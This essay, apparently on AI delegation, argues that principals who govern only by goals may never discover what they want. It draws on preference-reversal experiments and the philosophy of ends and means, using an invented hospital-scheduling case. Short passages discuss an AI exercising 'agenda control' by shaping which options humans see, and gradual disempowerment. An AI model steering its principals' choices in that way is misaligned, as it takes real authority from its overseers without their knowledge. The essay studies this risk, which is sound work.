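# Whether Principals Discover Their Own Goals Only by Seeing Concrete Decisions

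## The argument and its terms

People who hand work to others usually tell them what to achieve and what to avoid, and leave the other decisions to them. Ministers do this with civil servants and hospital boards with managers, and a growing number of people and firms now do it with AI systems that carry out long tasks under little supervision. Economists have long studied the risk that whoever does the work has aims of their own. A less familiar argument holds that delegation can fail even when everyone does the work faithfully. According to this argument, people find out what they want largely by facing particular tradeoffs, and someone who only sets goals no longer faces any, so the goals stay vague or go out of date.

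### Principals, agents and intent

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. An *agent* is whoever carries out the principal's instructions, here usually an AI system. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, defines the principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the models, and the users. Other people may have interests that the model should respect without being its principals. For example, when a hospital's management runs the system, the patients on a waiting list have such interests but are not principals.

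AI systems increasingly delegate parts of their tasks to other AI systems, which may delegate in turn, forming a *delegation chain*. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that each link transfers authority and responsibility as well as work. Under Anthropic's rules, a Claude model that directs subagents takes the role of the business or user for each of them, so the subagent's immediate principal is a machine. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misreadings of intent can spread quickly down a long chain, because each agent carries out without scrutiny any instruction that does not trigger a safety rule. One safeguard is a cap on the number of links, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes among its types of delegation. The cap limits who may act, but it gives the last agent no information about what the human at the top would have wanted.

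*Intent* means what the principal wants done, including what they have not put into words. Anthropic asks its models to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", which are standards the user might not mention even when asked. Someone who wants a bug fixed presumably does not want the program rewritten in another language. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give a similar case in which a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover. They describe this as a new kind of principal-agent problem, in which the agent has no rival preferences and the problem arises because the human cannot spell out their own.

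The traveller, however, disliked long layovers all along. One more sentence in the instruction would have solved the problem, and a well-informed agent could have guessed the dislike without it. The argument here goes further, to cases where the principal has not yet worked out part of what they want. If the principal then relied on *governing by goals*, which means setting aims and limits without seeing the decisions made under them, the agent would have no correct answer to guess about that part.

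### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital director tells an AI system to shorten surgical waits without lowering quality. The system has 60 free theatre hours. It can schedule 60 cataract operations of one hour each or 15 spinal operations of four hours each, and surgeons would do either list equally well.

The instruction leaves open whether to count patients or suffering. Let the relief from one cataract operation count as 1 and the relief from one spinal operation as *w*. The cataract list is then worth 60 and the spinal list 15*w*, so the spinal list is better whenever *w* is above 4. If the director counts patients, *w* is 1 and the cataract list is better by 60 to 15. If she thinks a spinal patient in severe pain matters ten times as much, the spinal list is better by 150 to 60. A mixed list raises the same question, since every spinal operation on it displaces four cataract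 patients.

This is a *concrete decision*, a choice between particular options in which doing better on one value means doing worse on another. The director's goal is *underspecified* because it does not settle which option is right. Suppose the system counts patients. The average wait falls, the monthly report looks good, and the system has done what she asked. If she had seen the files of the fifteen people whose operations were delayed, she might have added a limit that had never occurred to her, such as that nobody in that much pain should wait longer than three months. If she would now change the goal if she learned what the system does under it, the goal has also gone *stale*.

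Agents may also close gaps that people have left open on purpose. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compares human and AI edits to machine-checked mathematics, where the marker "sorry" stands in for a proof step that someone has put off. At least 59% of each agent's modifications involved a definition containing such a marker, compared with about a fifth of the humans' modifications. The humans had often deferred a step so that work could continue elsewhere, but the agents took the marker as a request for help. The parallel with the hospital is loose, because a postponed proof is not a conflict of values, but here too the agents settled a matter that their principals had chosen to leave unsettled, and did so without disobeying them.

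### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. People form or learn many of their preferences by facing concrete decisions.
2. Stating goals in the abstract does not do the same work.
3. Governing by goals removes those decisions from the principal's view.
4. No other source of learning makes up the loss.

*Conclusion:* the principal's goals stay underspecified or go stale, although every agent obeys.

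The words "form or learn" in premise 1 cover two possibilities. The director may already have had a rough value of *w* and needed experience to find it, in which case her preference is *discovered*. Or she may have had none until she compared the two lists, in which case it is *constructed*. The argument works either way, but the remedies differ, since an agent could in principle infer a preference that already exists. *Agentic Web* (2025) takes the constructed view, citing psychological research in which the immediate context and the available options shape people's preferences as they decide. It concludes that an agent cannot simply ask a user for a complete utility function. The same research also poses a problem for the argument. In preference reversals, people reverse their ranking of the same options when an experimenter asks in a different way, and a preference that depends on presentation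 may be a poor guide to anyone's goals.

An experiment by Ellis and Huang, with money at stake, bears on the claim that abstract statements are less informative than decisions (premise 2). They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then choose between 13 new pairs. A model that received a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones. It predicted 71% when it received the written instructions instead, and two observed choices were enough to match that figure. When an AI system wrote the instructions in the subjects' place, those instructions predicted the later choices about as well as the earlier choices did.

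The gap is small, and the result bears on the premise only indirectly. The subjects wrote their instructions after making 13 choices, with those choices still on the screen, so all of them had seen concrete decisions before stating their goals. A director who has never seen a theatre list might do worse. Ellis and Huang also measured what a machine learns about a person, not what the person learns about themselves. The AI-written instructions succeeded, which suggests that words can express this kind of preference well enough but that people struggle to find them. Perhaps the most worrying finding for the director is that when subjects had to pick which of the two agents would act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance, so people may not notice when their own instructions leave too much out.

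Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since governing by goals means not seeing the decisions. How far delegation to AI will take this form is an open question. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents that one expert can reliably oversee as still unknown, and they expect it to vary with the task. Even a person who signs off on a decision may not have seen the choice behind it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for a related mechanism in which the AI has no vote but shapes the options that humans see, and they never learn of the ones it leaves out. If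 the hospital's system offers the director three schedules, all of them mostly cataracts, she picks one every week but never faces the more important decision of whether cataracts should fill most of the schedule.

Premise 4, that nothing else makes up the loss, is the most vulnerable of the four because a single adequate substitute would refute it. The director could read complaints, talk to surgeons or look at a random sample of lists. She could also explore alternatives in advance. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which people compare the predicted consequences of rival goals while the working system keeps pursuing the current one until they formally adopt another. In its example, a community weighs energy output against land preservation before revising an investment goal. This is a design pattern, not a test of whether people learn from it what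 real decisions would have taught them. The paper also warns that the selection of alternatives can itself influence preferences.

### "Only" and "much better"

In the strong version of the argument, people learn what they want *only* by seeing concrete decisions, while in the weak version they learn it *much better* that way. The strong version is hard to defend as a general claim, because most principals start with many settled preferences. The director, for example, knows before she sees any list that she does not want surgeons to operate on healthy people. The strong version is at least arguable if it is restricted to conflicts between values that the principal has never had to weigh.

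The weak version is more plausible but proves less. It implies that goals set from a distance will be worse than they could have been, not that they must fail. How much worse depends on how often values conflict and how much is at stake. The weak version also makes the argument depend mostly on premise 4, because if seeing decisions is merely the best way for principals to learn their goals, an easier way may be good enough.

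### Seeing a decision, making it, and seeing its results

"Facing" a decision can mean three things, as the hospital example shows. The director *sees* the decision if she looks at both lists and learns which one the system chose. She *makes* it if she chooses between them herself. She *sees its results* if she learns six months later how the patients fared. She can do any of these without the others. For example, a dashboard of waiting times shows her results but not the choices that led to them.

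People who delegate to AI seem to make similar distinctions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants gave separate answers about how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. A principal might therefore gladly hand over the work but still want to monitor it or make the consequential decisions.

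The difference matters because the premises do not obviously concern the same thing. The evidence that people construct preferences while deciding is about making decisions, whereas premise 3 is about no longer seeing them. If people learn what they want only by making decisions, full transparency would not help the director, who could read every theatre list and learn little about their own goals.

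The nearest existing version of this argument is the philosopher Ruth Chang's. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines hard choices as those between options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The choice between sixty cataracts and fifteen spines may well be an example. In a 2025 talk at Oxford, which Cheng summarised in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that people resolve hard choices by committing themselves to an option, and that this commitment determines the values they have afterwards. A machine might predict the commitment correctly, but she argued that human and machine values will diverge unless the human actually makes it.

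Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that current designs can recognise such choices. He argues that agents that rely on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify options that lack a common measure, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. Because his argument is about how such optimisers work, it leaves open whether a language model instructed to flag conflicts like the director's would miss them. Chang's account also depends on parity, a contested idea in the theory of value, but someone who rejects parity can still accept that people learn from choosing.

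### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. It argues that these systems now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and buying and partly because the systems need human participation to function, and that AI weakens both influences. This can happen even while each AI system meets its own specification. The argument here adds to this concern. If governing by goals also leaves people less sure of what they want, even those who keep the formal right to steer these systems will know less about where to steer them. The paper does not discuss people failing to learn their own goals. It defines alignment as the degree to which a system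 satisfies what humans want, and its concern is that those wants will lose influence. It does note that culture shapes preferences, and that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee, which supports premise 3, but it infers from this only that people will lose influence.

Their thesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The argument about goals does not need that assumption, since it could hold for one hospital with present-day software. It also describes something much less severe than disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to disempowerment, by weakening the institutions through which people revise objectives. It does not count dependence or temporary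 delegation alone, because people must also have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining influence. A hospital director who has lost track of what she wants from her operating theatres still has such a means, since she can ask to see next week's list.

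## Preferences that are revealed, discovered or constructed

Premise 1 says that people form or learn many of their preferences by facing concrete decisions. Whether that is true depends on what a preference is before anyone acts on it, which psychologists and economists have disputed for decades. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), introduces the dispute with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

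The umpire who calls pitches as they are represents the usual assumption in economics, that people know their preferences fully and *reveal* them by choosing. The one who calls them as he sees them represents the view that preferences exist before anyone asks about them, but people report them with some error. The discovery view adds that these errors shrink with practice. The last umpire represents the construction view, that preferences don't exist until someone asks about them. If people already knew all their preferences, premise 1 would be false, and the hospital director could write down her value of *w* and leave the theatre lists to the system. On the discovery and construction views, premise 1 could be true.

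Much of the evidence comes from tests of *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of measuring someone's preference between two options should give the same ranking. If a woman says a bet is worth exactly 10 dollars to her, she should prefer the bet to any smaller sum and prefer any larger sum to the bet. Slovic compares this to weighing two objects, where a pan balance and a sliding scale should show the same object to be heavier.

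People also violate a companion principle, that preferences should not depend on how the same facts are worded. According to the preface of *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a later collection with the same title as Slovic's article, people are far more likely to agree to a medical procedure if they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead. The legal scholar Claire Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that this is a mistake, since the two sentences state the same fact. But she argues that constructing preferences is not irrational in general, because people often lack, with good reason, a complete and stable ranking of what they want. Failures of procedure invariance are harder to dismiss as mistakes, because it is often unclear which of the two answers is wrong.

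### Preference reversals

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the early studies on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 for the safe bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 for the long shot, so someone could reasonably prefer either. Each gambler chose one of the two and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About half chose each bet, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% reversed their preference by pricing the long shot higher.

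Reversals can cost money. Suppose a gambler prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 14 chips, let her swap it for the safe bet, then buy the safe bet back for 8. She would be 6 chips poorer and have no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who persisted in this pattern, as some did, could keep losing money this way indefinitely.

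A reversal has two possible explanations. One is that the gambler's preferences are *intransitive*, meaning that they go round in a circle and no method could turn them into a consistent ranking. The other is that choosing and pricing each give a consistent ranking but the rankings differ, so procedure invariance fails. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found a way to tell these apart. They added a sum of cash that lay between the two prices a person had named, and had people choose between the cash and each bet. For the gambler above, who prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the sum could be 10 chips, and her answers would have these meanings:

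| 10 chips or the long shot? | 10 chips or the safe bet? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 chips | Her preferences are intransitive |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| 10 chips | Safe bet | She did both |

People reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Of these reversals, 10% were intransitive and 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot caused nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. As Slovic points out, it does not imply that the choices show what people truly prefer and that all the bias is in the prices.

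The researchers attributed the reversals to people giving more weight to amounts of money when they have to answer in money. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals can also occur without risk. In another test, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

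### Choosing and matching

A road safety problem that Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published in 1988 is much closer to the choices a hospital director makes than gambles with chips are. In it, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the transport ministry is considering two programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people favoured X, which saves more lives.

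Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. This task is called *matching*, and each answer implies a choice between the original programmes. Someone who writes that X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a choice of X.

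X saves 70 more lives than Y for another $43 million, or about $614,000 for each additional life. If people value every life equally, two-thirds of those who chose between X and Y valued a life at more than that, while almost everyone who did the matching task valued it at less, even though the two questions should be equivalent.

Tversky and colleagues used the name *prominence effect* for people's tendency to give the attribute they think more important more weight when choosing between options than when matching them. When choosing, people can simply take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and to defend to others. That reasoning isn't enough for matching, which requires a number that makes the options equally good. Slovic had seen something similar in earlier work, where people adjusted pairs of options until they were equally good and had to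 choose between them in a later session. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute rather than choosing at random.

A system could give the hospital director a matching task by asking how many cataract operations would do as much good as one spinal operation. It could also show her the two lists and ask her to choose. If severe pain is the prominent attribute for her, she might answer "three", which implies that she prefers the cataract list, and then choose the spinal list when she sees both.

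This is good evidence for premise 2, that stating goals in the abstract does not give the same results as deciding. It is weaker evidence that deciding is a better way for principals to discover their goals. A concrete decision is supposed to make the principal face a tradeoff, but if Tversky and colleagues are right about how people choose, many people avoid it. The people given the matching task did have to face the tradeoff, because they had to say how much money a life was worth.

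### Reversals that disappear

Economists saw the early results as a threat and tried to get rid of them. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including that subjects might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they ran new experiments that addressed all thirteen, and the reversals persisted. Other researchers raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the subject, and got much the same result. A few years later, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but said economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

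Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. Results like these are the main support for Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis*, which he set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, and the anomalies in laboratories are beginners' errors. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss a similar view, that the anomalies are errors in what people say they prefer and leave standard theory intact.

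If Plott's hypothesis is right, premise 1 is true in a fairly optimistic form, because principals who decide often enough and see the results will end up knowing what they want. But the market experiments do not quite establish the hypothesis. A trader who loses money whenever her prices and choices disagree has a reason to make them agree, whichever was closer to what she wanted. She may also just be learning how the market works. Braga and Starmer call this "institutional learning" and distinguish it from "value learning", in which people learn about their own tastes. Only value learning would help the director. Their later paper with Steven Humphrey, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies–and creates new ones* (2009), adds a further complication, stated in its title. Kahneman rejected Plott's argument, as Sugden notes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024).

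Feedback does seem to matter, though. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that contradicts the standard theory of decisions under risk. Repeating the choices made the pattern less common only when people saw the results.

### Preferences that nobody discovers

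Even if Plott is right that there is something to discover, people may stop looking too soon. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a person who learns how much she likes something only by consuming it, so she sometimes has to pass up an option that looks better to get information. Delaney and colleagues tested how willing people are to do this. They recruited 646 people online to play a game in which they bought invented fruits. For each player, the experimenters set a fixed value for each fruit, between 50 and 80 points. Players began with a rough guess at each value and learned the true one by buying a unit. They could also buy bread, which was always available and always worth 65 points.

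Most players tried most of the fruits, but many stopped before trying them all. In games of 10 rounds, 15.9% of players tried every fruit, and in games of 20 rounds, 50.2% did. Players were less likely to learn a fruit's value if it rarely appeared or if their first guess was low. By the end, their choices looked settled. Of the people who played 20 rounds, 86% tried nothing new in the last three, although about two-fifths had still not tried every fruit that was better than bread. Delaney and colleagues conclude that stable choices do not show that people know their preferences, because someone who has stopped trying new things will also choose consistently.

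The players also became too pessimistic. At the start, their guesses were right on average. Players who overestimated a fruit tended to buy it and learn its true value, while players who underestimated it left it alone and never learned. By round 20, the average guess about an untried fruit was more than 15 points below its true value.

The director could get stuck in the same way. If her considered value of *w* is 6 but her first guess is 3, the system schedules cataracts every week, because the spinal list is better only when *w* is above 4. Nothing she sees corrects her guess, and each week she gets a list worth 60 instead of one worth 90. If her first guess had been 10 and her considered value 3, she would have got spinal lists, seen the results and perhaps changed her mind.

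The experiment cannot show that real preferences work like this, because the experimenters assigned the values, which guaranteed a right answer. The losses were also modest, with players earning 85% of the maximum in the short games and 90% in the long ones. Part of the shortfall came from plain errors, since in about a fifth of their choices people bought a fruit they knew was worse than another on offer. A later theoretical paper, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), argues that people are less likely to learn their preferences for things that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. Many of the hardest decisions in an organisation fit that description. For example, a director might decide only once or twice in her career whether to close a ward.

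### What kind of experience settles preferences

A middle position between Plott and Slovic is that people construct their preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones as they gain experience. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tried to find which parts of experience have this effect. They needed something their 84 student participants had no views on, so they used unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points the listener earned for enduring it.

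In the first stage, one group read descriptions of the noises and another also listened to them. A third group made easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points. The last group made hard choices, which involved tradeoffs. All the students then made 45 hard choices between new noises and finally rated them. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often the choices contradicted the ratings.

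The students who had begun with easy choices were the most confident of their preferences in the second stage, and those who had begun with hard choices were the least confident. Hoeffler and Ariely also report that the hard choosers were more consistent, but this result is less certain because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. Still, every group except the hard choosers became significantly more consistent over the 45 choices, which would make sense if the hard choosers had already done most of their learning.

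If the finding holds, it complicates oversight, because a principal who approves many easy cases may come to feel that she knows what she wants without having learned much about it. She would learn more only from cases where her values conflict, and those would probably leave her feeling less sure.

Hoeffler and Ariely's second study bears on whether principals need to make decisions themselves or only see them. They showed 182 students pairs of products, such as two microwave ovens. Half chose between the products and half just read about them. Each student then said how important each attribute was and gave a range of acceptable values around the answer. The choosers gave slightly narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant. When a third product was added, the readers became more certain, while the choosers hardly changed. Making the decision may have helped, but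 students who only read about the options seem to have learned something too. However, the students were judging importance for the average student, not for themselves.

In the third study, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens and then rated them all. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and still did so 49% of the time in the second, even though the appliance was familiar.

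Consistent preferences are an uncertain sign of discovery, because people can build them on an arbitrary starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this *coherent arbitrariness* in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones. Yet nearly all of them offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so their prices were consistent relative to each other even though the general level was partly arbitrary. The size of the effect is in doubt, because when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found that the arbitrary number had very little influence on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices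 for lotteries.

Some preferences may not be constructed. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things that may stay dormant until people encounter those things. Someone who likes a new kind of product on first use may not have constructed that preference from how the shop displayed it. This fits the intuition that the director cared about people in severe pain before she read any files. It is less clear that such a disposition determines how many cataract operations she would consider worth one spinal operation.

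### Whether a constructed preference lasts

Premise 1 also requires that what people get from a decision outlasts it. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004), 80 students rated features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, and then chose between two job offers. One offer had the better commute and office, and the other had the better salary and holidays. The experimenters placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Location decided the choice for most students and also changed how they rated the other features. Those who took the job with the private office now thought that a private office mattered more than they had before, although a building's location has no bearing on how much a private office matters.

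In a second experiment, the students had to postpone their decision because one of the employers might be bought out. Those leaning towards the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings in its favour, so they were not just justifying a choice after making it. Those leaning towards the other job had not yet shifted theirs to any reliable extent.

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues then asked how long the shifts last. They had 28 students rate job features, choose a job, rate the features again, and return a week later to rate them a third time. By then the desirability ratings had returned to about their starting levels. In a follow-up with 82 students and two job choices, the shifts disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups, but not in the group that had given up a short commute and a private office for a higher salary.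 They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and that these preferences do not constrain later decisions. They see this as useful because people can make hard choices without carrying the constructed preferences into every later one.

It is less useful for the argument about delegation. If the director comes to care more about severe pain while choosing the spinal list, but a week later cares about it only as much as before, seeing the lists has not clarified her goal, and her next instruction will be as vague as the last.

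How much this matters depends on how far the experiment generalises. The jobs were imaginary and the students had nothing at stake. They learned before the final ratings that neither job was still available, so they had no reason to think about the jobs again. Simon and colleagues, citing Hoeffler and Ariely, expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to people. They expect the same when people keep returning to a decision, as when a driver regrets his choice of car every time he buys petrol. The director's decisions are new to her at first and recur every week, so shifts in her preferences may last.

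The importance ratings, which correspond most closely to the director's *w*, also fit the conclusion less well than the desirability ratings. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.6, and it was still 4.8 a week later. With 28 students this may be noise, but it is not evidence that the weights returned to their earlier values.

The students could also learn only a limited amount, because they already knew what a commute and a cubicle were. The director might find out from the files that some patients cannot sleep or work while they wait, and there is no reason to expect her to forget that within 15 minutes. Such facts can change a goal permanently, even if the feelings that came with the choice soon fade. She could also make her preference last by writing down a rule while the case is fresh, such as the three-month limit for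 patients in severe pain, but she would be writing it when her preference was strongest. Simon and colleagues suggest that people regret some decisions because the chosen option later seems less attractive than it did at the time.

### What each view implies for a principal

If principals discover their preferences, there is a right answer about *w*, and the director can be wrong about it. A good method of asking her then gets close to that answer with little effort. The results of Delaney and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should sometimes schedule a list that she does not expect to like, because otherwise she will not find out that her guess was too low. In the weeks when her guess was right, the list will be worse than the one she would have chosen, and someone has to decide whether real patients should be exposed to that.

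On the construction view, there may be no value of *w* for the agent to estimate, and the way it asks partly determines what the director ends up wanting. Slovic quotes a suggestion he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that designers of surveys on the value of the environment should think of themselves as architects, not archaeologists. They proposed a procedure that breaks a complex value into parts and combines them openly, so that respondents build an answer they can defend. Two directors might follow such a procedure carefully and reach different values of *w* without either making a mistake.

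The construction view also implies that whoever runs the procedure influences the resulting preferences. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while talking with their doctors, the doctors help to form them, even if they think they are staying neutral by explaining the options and leaving the choice to the patient. MacLean thought that doctors should help consciously and without dominating the patient, and that this would take a much longer conversation than usual. An AI system that prepares the director's theatre lists is in a similar position. Whether it asks her for a number or shows her two lists may decide which patients wait, and on this view she had no earlier preference she could use to judge which question to trust.

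## Whether ends can be settled before means

The experiments on preference reversals show that people may rank options one way when they state a value for each and another way when they choose between them. Philosophers and students of government have long argued about a broader version of premise 2, which is whether people can decide on their aims before they consider how to achieve them. If they can, a principal loses little by setting goals and leaving the rest to an agent.

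### The case for settling ends first

In instrumental reasoning, a person starts from an end and looks for the best means to it. Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, and many readers have taken him to mean that people deliberate only about means. David Hume held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that the wants themselves cannot come from reason.

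This view doesn't require superhuman foresight. In *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959), the political scientist Edward Banfield counts a decision as rational if the decision-maker considers the alternatives and their consequences as fully as time and resources allow. He defines a plan as a sequence of acts that belong together as means to an end. He calls acts without that connection "opportunistic", however sensible each one is. For example, a hospital director who judged every operating list separately might make fifty good decisions a year and still have no policy on waiting times.

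Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) develops the view furthest in decision analysis. Keeney objected to waiting for a set of alternatives and then asking which is best, because people who do this consider only options that someone has already thought of. He advised them to list everything they care about in the decision and ask why each item is important. If an item is important because it serves a further aim, it is a means objective. If they can only answer that it is part of what they care about, it is a fundamental objective. They then choose a measure for each fundamental objective and decide how much of one they would give up for a certain amount of another, before creating and comparing alternatives.

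If someone asked the director why shorter waits matter, she might say that some waiting patients are in pain and others cannot work. She would then have learned, without seeing a theatre list, that her goal should mention pain. If a system later offered her three schedules made up mostly of cataract operations, she would know to ask for a different kind of schedule.

Keeney did not think people could state their values entirely in the abstract. He considered it a common mistake to ask whether one objective matters more than another without saying how much of each is at stake. For example, whether pain matters more than waiting depends on how much pain and how long a wait. So the director needs a rough idea of what 60 theatre hours can achieve before she can set her tradeoffs, but she does not need to see the decisions themselves.

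People seem to do Keeney's first step badly without help. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney reported in 2008 that people left out nearly half of the objectives they later picked from a longer list as relevant to them. The missing objectives mattered almost as much to them as the ones they had named. This supports premise 2, because people's unaided statements of their goals left out a great deal, but it counts against premise 4, because a list was enough to reveal the missing objectives.

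### Dewey on ends-in-view

The philosopher John Dewey (1922) argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* that ends arise during activity, not before it, and redirect it. He called them *ends-in-view*, foreseen consequences that people use to guide what they are doing now. In his example, people threw things before they had targets, noticed the results, liked some of them, and then set up targets to make throwing more interesting.

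According to Dewey, an end begins as a wish and becomes an aim only when someone works out what would bring it about. People could wish to fly, but they had no real aim until they studied how a bird stays in the air. By this standard, "shorten surgical waits" is still close to a wish until someone turns it into operations and hours. In the hypothetical hospital, the AI system does that out of the director's sight.

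Dewey also had a moral objection to fixed ends, which he called "frozen and isolated". Every act has many effects, and a person who concentrates on one can miss the others, as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. He argued that overlooking the means lets people avoid noticing consequences that would have stopped them from acting. He thought statesmen and business executives were especially prone to this.

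Dewey's remedy was to treat value judgements as hypotheses. People should act on a judgement, see whether they value the consequences, and revise the judgement if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a person who discovers that ice cream gives her stomach aches. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or switching to a lactose-free kind, and forms a new desire for the lactose-free kind.

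A defender of the ends-first view can reply that the ice cream eater wanted pleasant food without pain all along and has only learned a fact about ice cream. The same reply can be made to much of what Dewey says about consequences. If the reply is correct, an agent that knew the facts could have bought the right ice cream for her. The reply works less well for another of the encyclopedia's examples, the connoisseur, who likes a thing for reasons a novice could not give. It is hard to see how the novice could already have had a preference about features she had not learned to notice.

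### Deliberating about ends

Later philosophers questioned whether people deliberate only about means. In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that if the end really were fixed, finding the means would be a technical problem with little to deliberate about. People deliberate when something that serves one of their ends would harm another, and they are then deciding between ends. For example, scheduling software can work out how to fit 60 cataract operations into a week, but deciding whether the hospital should do so requires deliberation in Kolnai's sense.

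Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle left room for this. Aristotle's phrase for what people deliberate about means roughly "what is toward the end". Wiggins took it to cover both causes of the end, as when a drug relieves pain, and constituents, whose existence already counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. Living near one's grandchildren, for example, may be part of a good retirement, so someone who decides to include it is deciding what a good retirement is. Wiggins concluded that, for Aristotle, working out what the end consists in is an intellectual task that belongs to practical wisdom. Other scholars dispute this reading of Aristotle, but the distinction is useful even if they are right.

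It gives a rough way to tell what a principal can safely hand over. If the director asks for fewer infections after surgery, the system can look for causes and she can judge its work by the infection rate. But she actually asked for fewer infections "without lowering quality". If the system measures quality by how few complications there are, when quality could have meant less pain or a return to work, it has partly decided what counts as success. She could not detect this from the results alone, because the system would report them by the standard it had chosen.

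### Specifying an end

Henry Richardson described a method for this kind of deliberation, called *specification*, in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990) and *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means adding clauses that say, for example, who it applies to, when, or by what means. The clauses must be relevant to the original end, and anything that satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one. Richardson proposed specification as an alternative to two familiar ways of applying principles to cases. Deducing the answer fails when a principle is vague or conflicts with another, and when principles are weighed against each other, it is often unclear what justifies the weights.

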